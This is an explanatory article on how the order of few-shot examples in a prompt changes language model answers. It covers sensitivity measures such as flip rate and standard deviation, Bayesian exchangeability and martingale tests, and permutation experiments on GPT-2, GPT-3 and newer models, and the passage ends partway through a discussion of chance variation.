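# How the order of in-context examples changes what a language model infers

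## In-context examples and how the effect of their order is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers set during training. With in-context learning, a user puts a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, and the model does the same task on a new input with no change to its weights.

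Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define this formally. The model receives a query x, a list Y of possible answers, and a context C, which holds k examples and sometimes an instruction. It scores every possible answer and returns the one with the highest score:

answer = the y in Y with the largest f(y, C, x)

Each worked input and answer in C is an in-context example (papers also say "demonstration" or "shot"). The definition treats C as a set, and a set has no order. A prompt does have one, because whoever writes it has to put some example first and some example last. Here is a prompt for labelling film reviews, with four examples and a query:

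```
Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
Review: A warm film with a superb lead. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
Review: Slow to start, but the ending stayed with me. Sentiment:
```

And here is the same prompt in a second order:

```
Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
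Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm film with a superb lead. Sentiment: positive
Review: Slow to start, but the ending stayed with me. Sentiment:
```

A person would learn the same thing about the task from two prompts that contain the same labeled reviews in different orders. The reviews don't refer to one another, and their order carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable). Yet a model can label the same new review "positive" after one prompt and "negative" after the other. Why does the order change the model's inference, and how does that affect its test score?

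A permutation is one particular order of a fixed set of examples. Four examples have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, eight have 40,320, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Researchers can test every order of four examples, as Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) did in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. For larger sets, they sampled at most 24 orders. They cut this to 12 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the largest model they tested, because OpenAI charged for every query. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) also tests all 24 orders of four examples and a sample of the orders of ten.

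The number of queries needed grows quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten example sets in ten orders each on 500 questions, which took 50,000 queries for one model on one dataset. Testing every order of a single eight-example set on those questions would take about 20 million.

A study that samples only a few orders will also tend to miss the extremes, so the worst order it reports may not be the worst possible. If one order in a hundred is disastrous, a random draw of 24 orders has about a 21% chance of including such an order, and a draw of ten has under a 10% chance.

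### Other things in a prompt that can change places

Researchers use "order sensitivity" for several effects, and three of them are easy to confuse with the order of examples.

Option order is the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They rotated the options so that each one appeared under every letter. The model scored 81.84%, but its choice of answer changed between rotations on 20.26% of the questions.

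Premise order is the order of the facts within one problem. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built logic puzzles from rules such as "if A then B" and shuffled the rules. On puzzles that needed twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in the other arrangements. Some weaker models' accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points.

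Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured a much smaller change than the 2024 study, but they compared one random order with another, whereas the 2024 study compared a helpful order with unhelpful ones. Their puzzles were about who stands in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people. Reshuffling the already random premises moved GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 93.2%. This small change is no evidence that newer models have stopped benefiting from a helpful order.

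Block order is the order in which whole parts of the prompt appear. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, placed the passage in reading-comprehension tests either before the question and its options or after them. Across 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last. They attribute the gap to the causal mask, the rule in most language models that each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on tokens that come before it. When the options come before the passage, the model encodes them without information from the passage.

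The evidence for this explanation is good. Models without a causal mask showed almost no gap. With the passage last, accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, as expected if the model needed to encode the options again with access to the passage.

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole group to different positions in the prompt. Putting the group after the query changed over 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving correctness.

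A single prompt can involve all four kinds of order, as when a multiple-choice reading test with worked examples in front contains examples, options, premises and blocks. A study of example order has to keep the other three fixed. In the film-review prompts above, only the first four lines change order.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the range, which is the accuracy of the best order minus the accuracy of the worst. It shows how much accuracy a bad choice of order could lose. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*, a 2024 post that shares only its title with the paper by Li and colleagues, applies a similar measure to the order of answer options. GPT-4 scored above 90% on one benchmark but still had a gap of 13.1 points between its minimum and maximum scores. The range uses only two of the orders tested. It also tends to widen as a study samples more orders, so a range from 10 orders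 and a range from 24 are not directly comparable.

The standard deviation of accuracy across orders uses every order's score. Suppose five orders of one example set score 64, 70, 70, 70 and 76%, and five orders of another set score 64, 64, 70, 76 and 76%. Both sets have a range of 12 points, but their standard deviations are 3.8 and 5.4 points, because four orders in the second set score 6 points away from the average, compared with two in the first.

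Li and colleagues build their definition of order sensitivity on this. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy with example set i in order j, with M sets and P orders. Then

order sensitivity = the average, over the M sets, of the standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, P)

Averaging over several sets of examples reduces the influence of any one unusual set on the result. The same grid of accuracies also gives selection sensitivity, which is how much accuracy varies when the examples themselves are replaced. It is the standard deviation of accuracy across the sets for a fixed order j, averaged over the orders. Because it is not obvious what "the same order" means for two sets with no example in common, Li and colleagues sort every set alphabetically (by label first, in classification tasks) and apply the same shuffle to each sorted list.

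Range and standard deviation both start from accuracy, which is already an average over many questions. The third measure looks at individual answers and asks what share of them change. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, write it as follows for a query x, an original order σ, and a collection P of other orders:

sensitivity of x = (1/|P|) × the number of orders σ′ in P for which f(x, σ′) ≠ f(x, σ)

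Here f is the label the model returns. Averaging over all queries gives a figure for the whole test. The calculation uses only the model's answers, so it can be done without knowing the correct ones.

The flip rate is a stricter version. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) defines it for answer options as the share of questions whose answer is not the same under every order tested, and the same definition applies to in-context examples. The two versions can give very different results. If a model labels a query "positive" in 23 of 24 orders and "negative" in one, the flip rate counts that query as a full flip. The 2022 formula gives it a sensitivity of one in 23, or about 4%, when the starting order is one of the 23 that agree. Adding orders to a study can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so a reported rate means little without the number of orders tested.

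### When the score stays still and the answers move

The third measure is needed because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The table shows the labels a model gave to ten invented film reviews with its examples in two different orders.

| Review | Correct label | Answer, order 1 | Answer, order 2 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | no |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | no |
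| 3 | positive | positive | negative | yes, right to wrong |
| 4 | negative | positive | negative | yes, wrong to right |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive | no |
| 6 | negative | negative | positive | yes, right to wrong |
| 7 | positive | negative | positive | yes, wrong to right |
| 8 | negative | negative | negative | no |
| 9 | positive | positive | positive | no |
| 10 | negative | positive | positive | no, wrong both times |

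Each order gets seven out of ten. The range is zero and so is the standard deviation, yet four answers in ten have changed.

Jiang and Zhai divide such pairs into three shares: those the model gets right both times (R), wrong both times (D), and right exactly once (U). Average accuracy is then R + U/2. In the table, R is 0.5, D is 0.1 and U is 0.4, which gives 0.7. These shares can't be calculated from the two scores alone. A model that scores seven out of ten both times may get the same seven right each time, or it may get only four right both times and change its answer on the other six.

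Real models show the same cancelling. On the standing-in-line puzzles, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on an equivalent version, a difference small enough to pass for noise. Underneath it, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, out of 1,800 pairs. (The equivalent version rephrased some premises as well as shuffling them, so order is not the only cause.)

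Two orders can get similar scores on a large test even when many answers change, because the gains and losses mostly cancel out. Suppose a fifth of the answers change between two orders, and each change is as likely to gain a point as to lose one. The two scores will typically differ by about 2 percentage points on a 500-question test, but by only about 0.6 on a 5,000-question test, even though a fifth of the answers still change.

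Ok and colleagues point out that a question with a stable answer adds the same amount to every order's score, so the accuracies of any two tested orders can differ by at most the flip rate. A low flip rate therefore guarantees a small range, but many answers can flip even when the range is small. High accuracy limits the flip rate, since every question that flips must be wrong under at least one order, but a model that averages 90% over four orders could still flip on 40% of the questions.

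A low flip rate also doesn't show that a model performs well, since a model that labels every review "positive" never flips. When Ok and colleagues combined a model's answers from each order of the options and its reverse, the flip rate fell partly because the model now chose the same wrong option every time. The flip rate therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy and cannot replace it.

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to order, because many systems choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Jiang and Zhai sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 again, the answers agreed 96.4% of the time. When they reshuffled the premises, agreement was 92.6%. Repeating the prompt unchanged would therefore have produced roughly half of the 7.4% of answers that changed after the shuffle.

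*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle both images and text, includes this control. It tests each item in six sampled orders and also repeats one fixed order six times. The number of runs should match because random variation is more likely to produce a flip across six runs than across two. Without such repeats, the flip rate for a model that samples its answers is an upper estimate of the effect of order.

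## Theory of when order should matter

Whether the order of examples should affect a model's answer depends on how the observations arose. A nurse who reads a patient's temperatures in the order they were taken can see whether the fever is rising, and would learn less from the same readings shuffled.

The condition under which it should not matter is exchangeability. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, call a sequence exchangeable if, for every length n, its first n observations have the same joint probability in every order:

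P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = P(zσ(1), zσ(2), …, zσ(n)) for every permutation σ

Flips of one coin are exchangeable, even if nobody knows the coin's bias and each flip is therefore evidence about the next. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because a warm day tends to follow a warm day. In a prompt, whole examples are the units that might be exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, expect question-and-answer pairs to be exchangeable but not the tokens inside them.

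### Three positives and one negative

Take four labelled reviews, three positive and one negative, and ignore their text, so that each label is like the flip of a coin that lands "positive" with unknown probability θ. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a weighting of the possible values of θ before any data. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that θ gives to the data. Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every θ between 0 and 1 starts with equal weight. Three positives and one negative have probability θ × θ × θ × (1 − θ), and the product is the same wherever the (1 − θ) stands. All four orders therefore lead to the same prediction:

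P(next is positive) = ∫ θ · θ³(1 − θ) dθ ÷ ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 2/3

With a uniform prior, the predicted probability that the next example is positive is always (positives + 1) / (examples + 2). Order changes the predictions along the way but not the final one. With three positives and one negative, the predictions run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 2/3 if the negative comes last and 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 if it comes first. Both orders end at 2/3 because the learner's final weighting of θ depends only on the number of examples and the number of positives, as Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*.

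A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti proves the converse. If a learner's predictions make an infinite sequence of observations exchangeable, they match the predictions of some Bayesian learner who treats the observations as independent draws from a source with an unknown parameter. For such data, ignoring order is therefore equivalent to exact Bayesian inference.

Another learner might give each example half the weight of the one after it, so the latest label counts as 1, the one before it as 1/2, then 1/4 and 1/8. Like the Bayesian learner, it adds one imaginary example of each label, which is equivalent to the uniform prior.

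- Negative last: (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) / (2 + 1.875) = 0.48
- Negative first: (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / (2 + 1.875) = 0.71

It would label the next review negative after the first order and positive after the second, on identical evidence.

### The martingale test

Researchers cannot observe a language model's prior directly, so they have to use its predictions to test whether it learns like an exact Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, did this with the martingale property, under which an exact Bayesian learner's expected prediction after one more example equals its current prediction.

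The Bayesian above has this property. Its current prediction is 2/3, which one more positive would raise to 5/7 and one more negative would lower to 4/7. It assigns probability 2/3 to a positive and 1/3 to a negative, so its expected next prediction is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as its current one. A learner whose expected next prediction differed from its current one would be revising its prediction without any new evidence.

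Under exchangeability, the fifth and sixth labels can be swapped without changing any probability, so given the first four, the two are equally likely to be positive. The probability for the fifth is the learner's current prediction. The probability for the sixth is the average of the predictions the learner might make after seeing the fifth, weighted by the probability of each label, so this average must equal the current prediction. The halving learner violates this requirement. When it predicts 0.71, another positive label would raise its prediction to 0.73 and a negative one would lower it to 0.48, which gives an average of 0.66.

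So a learner that fails the martingale test must be sensitive to order, but passing doesn't rule out strong sensitivity. Suppose the halving learner also halves the weight of its two imaginary examples each time. Every new prediction is then the midpoint between the old prediction and the latest label, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0. Under the learner's own probabilities, the latest label equals the old prediction on average, so the new prediction does too, and the learner passes the test exactly. But its prediction after our four reviews is 0.91 if the negative comes first and 0.47 if it comes last. Polson and Zantedeschi construct an opposite case for flips of a fair coin, a martingale in which the earliest flips move the prediction most.

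Falck and colleagues gave each model 20 to 100 observations, let it generate more, and looked for drift in the generated values. They used coin flips with three different biases, draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean, and invented patient records that listed fever and diagnosis. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The researchers compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half. They also tested whether a generated value resembled the next one more than it resembled later ones. To see how much variation chance alone would produce, they ran an exact Bayesian learner through the same procedure.

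On coin flips, most models stayed within that range when they had seen 50 flips and generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations became more frequent when the models generated 100 flips instead of 25. When Llama-2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after seeing 100, they drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. On draws from a bell curve with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short continuation, and GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.71, where a Bayesian model's would exceed 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

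This holds up as a claim about exact Bayesian learning. The failures over long continuations are the weaker part of the evidence because, as the paper itself notes, a small chance of going off course at each step adds up. A 1% chance per step becomes 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The short failures on the bell curve are harder to explain this way.

More recent tests have found a different pattern, in which predictions drift at first and then settle. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. On a commonsense question, Llama's answer probabilities settled after about five answers. *Position* (2025) reports the same pattern for prior-fitted networks, which are models trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their predictions drifted slightly over the first few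 steps. These results don't contradict those of Falck and colleagues (2024), who started with at least 20 observations in the prompt, while Kim and colleagues started with no earlier answers. Part of the early drift may also come from the oddness of asking for repeated answers. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked once and 50% when asked for a series of answers with no earlier ones in the prompt.

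None of these experiments measures order sensitivity directly. In their martingale checks, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observations for each continuation so that no single order would dominate the result, then examined what the model generated. The failed checks imply that the models' predictions depend on order somewhere, but they don't show how much reshuffling a prompt would change an answer.

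### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result but dispute its importance. They argue that the harm from a departure from order invariance can be large or negligible, and that a yes-or-no test doesn't show which.

The argument starts from log loss, a standard score for predictions. If a model gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so it loses 1 bit when p = 1/2, 2 bits when p = 1/4, and nothing when p = 1. The score depends only on the predictions the model made as the data arrived, not on what it would have predicted if the data had come in a different order.

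The next step is to compare the model with a Bayesian. If the Bayesian's probabilities are the right ones, the model's expected extra loss on each prediction equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

extra loss = Σ b(y) × log₂ [b(y) / q(y)]

Here b(y) is the Bayesian's probability for outcome y, q(y) is the model's, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The total over a whole sequence is exactly the model's extra loss from not being Bayesian. A model can break exchangeability at every step and still have little extra loss if its predictions stay close to the Bayesian ones.

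The third step separates out the part of the price that is due to order. Suppose a model reads the same examples in several orders and someone averages its predictions. Then

average extra loss of single orders = extra loss of the averaged prediction + J

where J is the gain from averaging, and J is never negative. The halving learner shows why. The table gives its loss in bits for each position of the one negative label, with the Bayesian for comparison. Expected loss assumes that the next label is positive with probability 2/3.

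| Order | Probability of positive | Loss if positive | Loss if negative | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative first | 0.710 | 0.495 | 1.784 | 0.925 |
| Negative second | 0.677 | 0.562 | 1.632 | 0.919 |
| Negative third | 0.613 | 0.706 | 1.369 | 0.927 |
| Negative last | 0.484 | 1.047 | 0.954 | 1.016 |
| Average of the four losses | – | 0.703 | 1.435 | 0.947 |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.621 | 0.687 | 1.400 | 0.925 |
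| Bayesian, any order | 0.667 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.918 |

Averaging the predictions from different orders gives a lower loss than the average of their separate losses, whichever label comes next. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the average loss of 0.703 is the loss of a single prediction of 0.614, the geometric mean of the four probabilities in the table. The averaged prediction is their ordinary mean, 0.621. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary mean, and a higher probability for the label that occurs means a lower loss. The averaged prediction therefore always has the lower loss, unless every order gives the same probability, in which case the two losses are equal.

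The guarantee covers the average order, not the best one. With the negative in second place, the learner does slightly better than the averaged prediction. Averaging also does not correct the learner's other fault. The learner discards old evidence in every order, so its averaged prediction is 0.621 instead of 2/3. On average, it loses 0.028 bits relative to the Bayesian, of which 0.022 is due to order and 0.007 remains after averaging (the figures are rounded).

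Chlon and colleagues show that a model can't be both close to the Bayesian predictor and very sensitive to order. The average squared difference between its predictions from two random orders is at most twice its average extra loss over the Bayesian predictor, measured in nats. If two orders typically give probabilities 0.3 apart, the model's extra loss must be at least 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits, per prediction.

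They then measured how much worse the models' predictions were than the Bayesian's. After 256 coin flips, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. (They mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' predictions so that no outcome had a probability near zero.) But few prompts hold 256 examples. On a task with four symbols, a closely related measure put Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orders, 0.116 bits from the Bayesian ones after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256. Order sensitivity matters mostly in short prompts, where the match is worst.

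Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 random orders of eight examples lowered its log loss on 1,200 MMLU questions from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in all 16 orders, so most of its errors there did not depend on order. Averaging reduced the loss more when the items in the prompt were passages of evidence for a factual question, by 0.104 natural-log units per token for Qwen2.5-7B and about a tenth of that for Llama-3.1-8B.

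This reply is weaker than it seems in two places. The first is any test that counts labels. The halving learner gives the opposite label in one order out of four, yet its extra log loss averages only 0.028 bits. A model whose probability for a label moves between 0.49 and 0.51 can flip its answer with almost no extra log loss. Log loss is the right measure for someone who uses the model's probabilities, but someone who uses only its top answer can see many flips even when the extra log loss is tiny.

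Falck and colleagues worried about the second use. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients is meaningless by design, yet the model's forecast could depend on which missing patient it fills in first. Because the model builds on its own output here, the total departure over the whole continuation matters. A loss of 0.02 bits per flip is trivial for the next flip but adds up to 2 bits over a hundred flips. The martingale test is more relevant for this use.

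### When order carries information

All of this assumes that the data are exchangeable and that the learner should treat them that way, but much data is not exchangeable. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ten flips after the switch, the order-blind Bayesian would typically still estimate the probability of heads at about 0.66. The halving learner's estimate would average about 0.38, much closer to the true 0.25. The Bayesian does better while the coin is stable. By the fiftieth flip its estimate is near 0.74, while the halving learner's averages 0.63 and jumps around with every flip.

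A Bayesian who thought from the start that the coin might change would also give recent flips more weight. Order sensitivity is therefore un-Bayesian only for a learner that assumes the data are exchangeable.

Gupta and colleagues found that a forgetting rule fitted the models better than a perfect memory. At each step, their rule multiplies the weight of the prior and all earlier examples by a fixed factor. A factor of one half gives the midpoint learner described earlier. The best-fitting factor was 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also reports factors below 1, for dice and bell curves that changed halfway. Forgetting was the better policy in both studies because the source did change, and neither fit shows how fast the same models would forget earlier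 flips of a coin whose bias stayed fixed.

Order should also matter in conversation. If a user asks for a table and later asks for a list instead, the later message overrides the earlier one, so a good assistant would reply differently if the two were swapped. Teachers also convey information through order when they put easy cases before hard ones or finish one rule before starting the next. Statisticians also question whether even the weaker martingale property should be a universal standard. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) calls it potentially limiting and lists useful prediction rules that violate it, including kernel estimators, which predict from the most similar past cases.

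Most of the text that language models learn from is ordered in this way. Falck and colleagues make this point and conclude that people should be careful about using the models on exchangeable data. It also makes order effects less surprising, because training on ordered text favours a model that uses order, and a few-shot prompt looks like any other text. The first film-review prompt shown earlier has two positive reviews followed by two negative ones. A reader who didn't know that the order was arbitrary might reasonably suspect that the reviews were getting worse.

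This defence is limited because the prompts in the 2024 tests stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, which makes their order irrelevant, and several models still failed. Such statements may have little effect. Gupta and colleagues found that a sentence giving the coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which put the probability of heads at roughly 60 to 80% regardless. Instruction-tuned models did better, mainly when the stated bias was extreme.

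### Which order effects count as errors

An order effect is an error when the examples were ordered randomly or arbitrarily and the query's correct answer doesn't depend on their order. Both conditions usually hold in few-shot benchmarks. A model's tendency to give recent examples more weight may be useful for text in general, but in these benchmarks it adds noise to the answers.

Sensitivity to order may not be an error when the examples are dated records from a changing source, when later examples correct or refer back to earlier ones, or when someone arranged them to teach. In those cases, ignoring order would be a mistake. Chlon and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend averaging only over orders that leave the task unchanged, even though positional encodings, which mark each token's position, can produce both order effects that are errors and those that are not.

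It is hard to tell whether order should matter when somebody has sorted the examples in a prompt by label, length or date without saying why. If the answer changes when the examples are reordered, the model may have picked up a real pattern or may have reacted to an order that means nothing, and the change alone doesn't show which. Shuffling the examples at random removes this ambiguity because it makes any set of examples exchangeable, even one from a drifting source. If the answer still depends on the order after shuffling, it depends on a random choice that carries no information about the task.

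## Permutation experiments and the size of the effect

A permutation experiment puts a fixed set of in-context examples in several orders and scores the model on each. The best known is the 2021 study by Lu and colleagues, which tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of GPT-3 on eleven text-classification tasks. The tasks included telling positive reviews from negative ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most prompts held four examples. For each model and task, the researchers drew five sets of examples, tried each set in 24 orders, and scored every run on 256 questions. For the largest GPT-3, they used only two sets, in 12 orders each.

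On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, some orders of the same four examples gave accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With its best order, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90%, close to the best systems of its day. A model trained on the whole dataset of more than 60,000 sentences scored 95%.

The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets, on SST-2 and on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The last column averages the standard deviations over all eleven tasks.

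| Model | SST-2 | Subj | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) | 5.9 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) | 7.6 |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) | 9.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) | 7.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) | 6.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) | 2.4 |

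These figures cover different example sets as well as different orders, so they don't isolate the effect of order. The spread rose with model size before it fell. The smallest GPT-2 scored close to chance on several tasks whatever the order, so its scores had little room to vary. The largest GPT-3's scores varied little on film reviews but still varied by 7 points on Subj.

Adding more examples raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models, but accuracy still varied widely with the order. A good order for one model was not reliably good for another. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by score, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05.

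The paper's numbers have changed as others have retold them, so the paper itself is the better source. Cobbina and Zhou cite it for swings of about 15% on arithmetic and commonsense questions, but it has no arithmetic task. Its drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is also easy to misread because it compares the same example order on two GPT-2 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 0.8 billion.

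### Order against choice of examples

In November 2025, Li and colleagues compared the effect of example order with the effect of example choice. Most work on in-context learning has treated the choice as important and the order as a detail. They used the grid described earlier, with ten example sets, ten orders of each set and 500 test questions. They tested fifteen models on seven datasets, five of classification or multiple choice and two of mathematics, with 8 to 28 examples in a prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points across example sets.

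The study tested GPT-5-nano, a small member of the GPT-5 family, and fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The abstract refers to GPT-5-nano as "GPT-5", but the limitations section states that the study leaves out the full-size model.

The paper also reports that larger models are steadier. Its own results support this only in part:

| Model family | Standard deviation across orders, in points |
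|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 2.23; 1.5B: 1.34; 3B: 1.29; 7B: 1.19 |
| Gemma | 2B: 2.17; 7B: 1.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 2.04; 9B: 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B: 1.57 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 1.84; 3B: 1.52; 8B: 2.77 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 1.5B: 3.62; 7B: 2.87 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 2.34 |

In four model families, larger models are less sensitive to the order of examples. Llama models become more sensitive at the largest sizes, and Gemma 3, the largest open model in the study, is more sensitive than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

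Both exceptions come from one or two datasets. Llama 8B varied by 8.8 points on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 types, and by 4.3 points on news locations. On the other five datasets it varied by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the 3B model and 2.0 for the 1B. Gemma 3 varied by 5.3 points on MMLU and by an average of 0.9 on everything else. Llama 8B's average accuracy on DBPedia was only 33%, compared with 78% for the 3B model, so the larger model probably had trouble with something in those prompts. Larger models usually vary less, but a large model that is steady on most tasks can still vary a lot on one, and an average over tasks hides this.

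The headline comparison of 1.97 with 2.25 needs some unpacking, because the two figures overlap. Suppose each accuracy in the grid depends on how good the example set is, how good the shuffle is in general, how well that shuffle happens to suit that set, and chance. Then

variance across orders = shuffle + fit + chance

variance across sets = example set + fit + chance

Swapping in new examples while keeping the same shuffle also changes how well the order suits the examples, so the figure for selection includes much of the effect of order. If all ten sets were equally good on average, and no shuffle were better than another in general, the figures for selection and order would be equal.

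Subtracting one variance from the other removes the shared part and leaves about 1.2 (2.25² − 1.97²). If no shuffle was better in general, the sets themselves differed by a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. This estimate is rough because the published figures average standard deviations, not variances. A difference this small makes the case for taking order seriously stronger than it is in the paper. For GPT-5-nano, the figure was higher for orders than for sets (2.34 against 1.98), which suggests that some shuffles were better across many sets. This is plausible in classification, where the same shuffle puts the labels in the same pattern every time.

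The comparison covers only sets drawn at random, and deliberate selection can have a much larger effect. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) picked the training examples that shared the most distinctive words with each query. On a dataset of banking questions, this beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Li and colleagues' results don't show that order matters as much as this kind of selection.

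### How much of the spread is chance

Accuracy would differ between orders even if no order were better than any other. Suppose a model is sure of its answer to 400 of 500 test questions and nearly undecided on the other 100. Any change to the prompt randomly tips each of those 100 answers toward right or wrong. The number of them it gets right then varies like the number of heads in 100 coin flips, with a standard deviation of 5 questions, or 1 percentage point of accuracy on the full test.

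In general, with q such questions out of n,

standard deviation from chance = 100 × √(q/4) / n points

This chance comes from which questions are on the test, so it is present even when a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. With such a model, rerunning an order reproduces its score exactly, which makes the score look reliable. A lead due to chance disappears only when the orders are tested on new questions.

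The gap between the best and worst orders overstates the effect of order, because chance alone produces a gap that grows with the number of orders tested. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap will typically be 3.1 points for ten orders and 3.9 points for 24. A paper could therefore report a gap of nearly 4 points between "good" and "bad" orders when all 24 were equally good.

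By the same formula, chance variation is greatest when all 256 questions are coin flips. The standard deviation would then be 3.1 points, and 24 orders would typically span about 12 points. Lu and colleagues found a far larger gap of 35 points on film reviews, so some of their orders really were better. At the other end of their table, the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which would arise by chance if just nine of the 256 questions were coin flips.

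The averages reported by Li and colleagues lie in between. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 1 point to their 1.97, subtracting the variances leaves √(1.97² − 1²), or 1.7 points, for the real differences between orders. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 1.19 points, the same subtraction leaves 0.6. These figures are illustrations, since the number of undecided questions is unknown, but they show that chance matters most for the models whose scores vary least.

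When a test is small, chance can make the effect of order look large. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-KNN*, used Llama-3.1-8B to detect Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture, and ran all 24 orders of four examples. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy on one test of 48 people ranged from 68.8% to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Chance would produce that standard deviation if the model were undecided on about 16 of the 48 people.

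Answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt when a model chooses its words partly at random. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to prompts affect models, divides the variation in right and wrong answers among question difficulty, the prompt, and differences between repeated runs. It ran each question only once per prompt, so it can't separate the last two and describes its figure for the prompt as an upper bound.

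A second set of questions separates good orders from lucky ones. Score every order on both sets. An order that is really better will tend to do well on both, while a lucky one will fall back to the average on the second. If the two sets are the same size, the correlation between the two lists of scores will be about

real variance / (real variance + chance variance)

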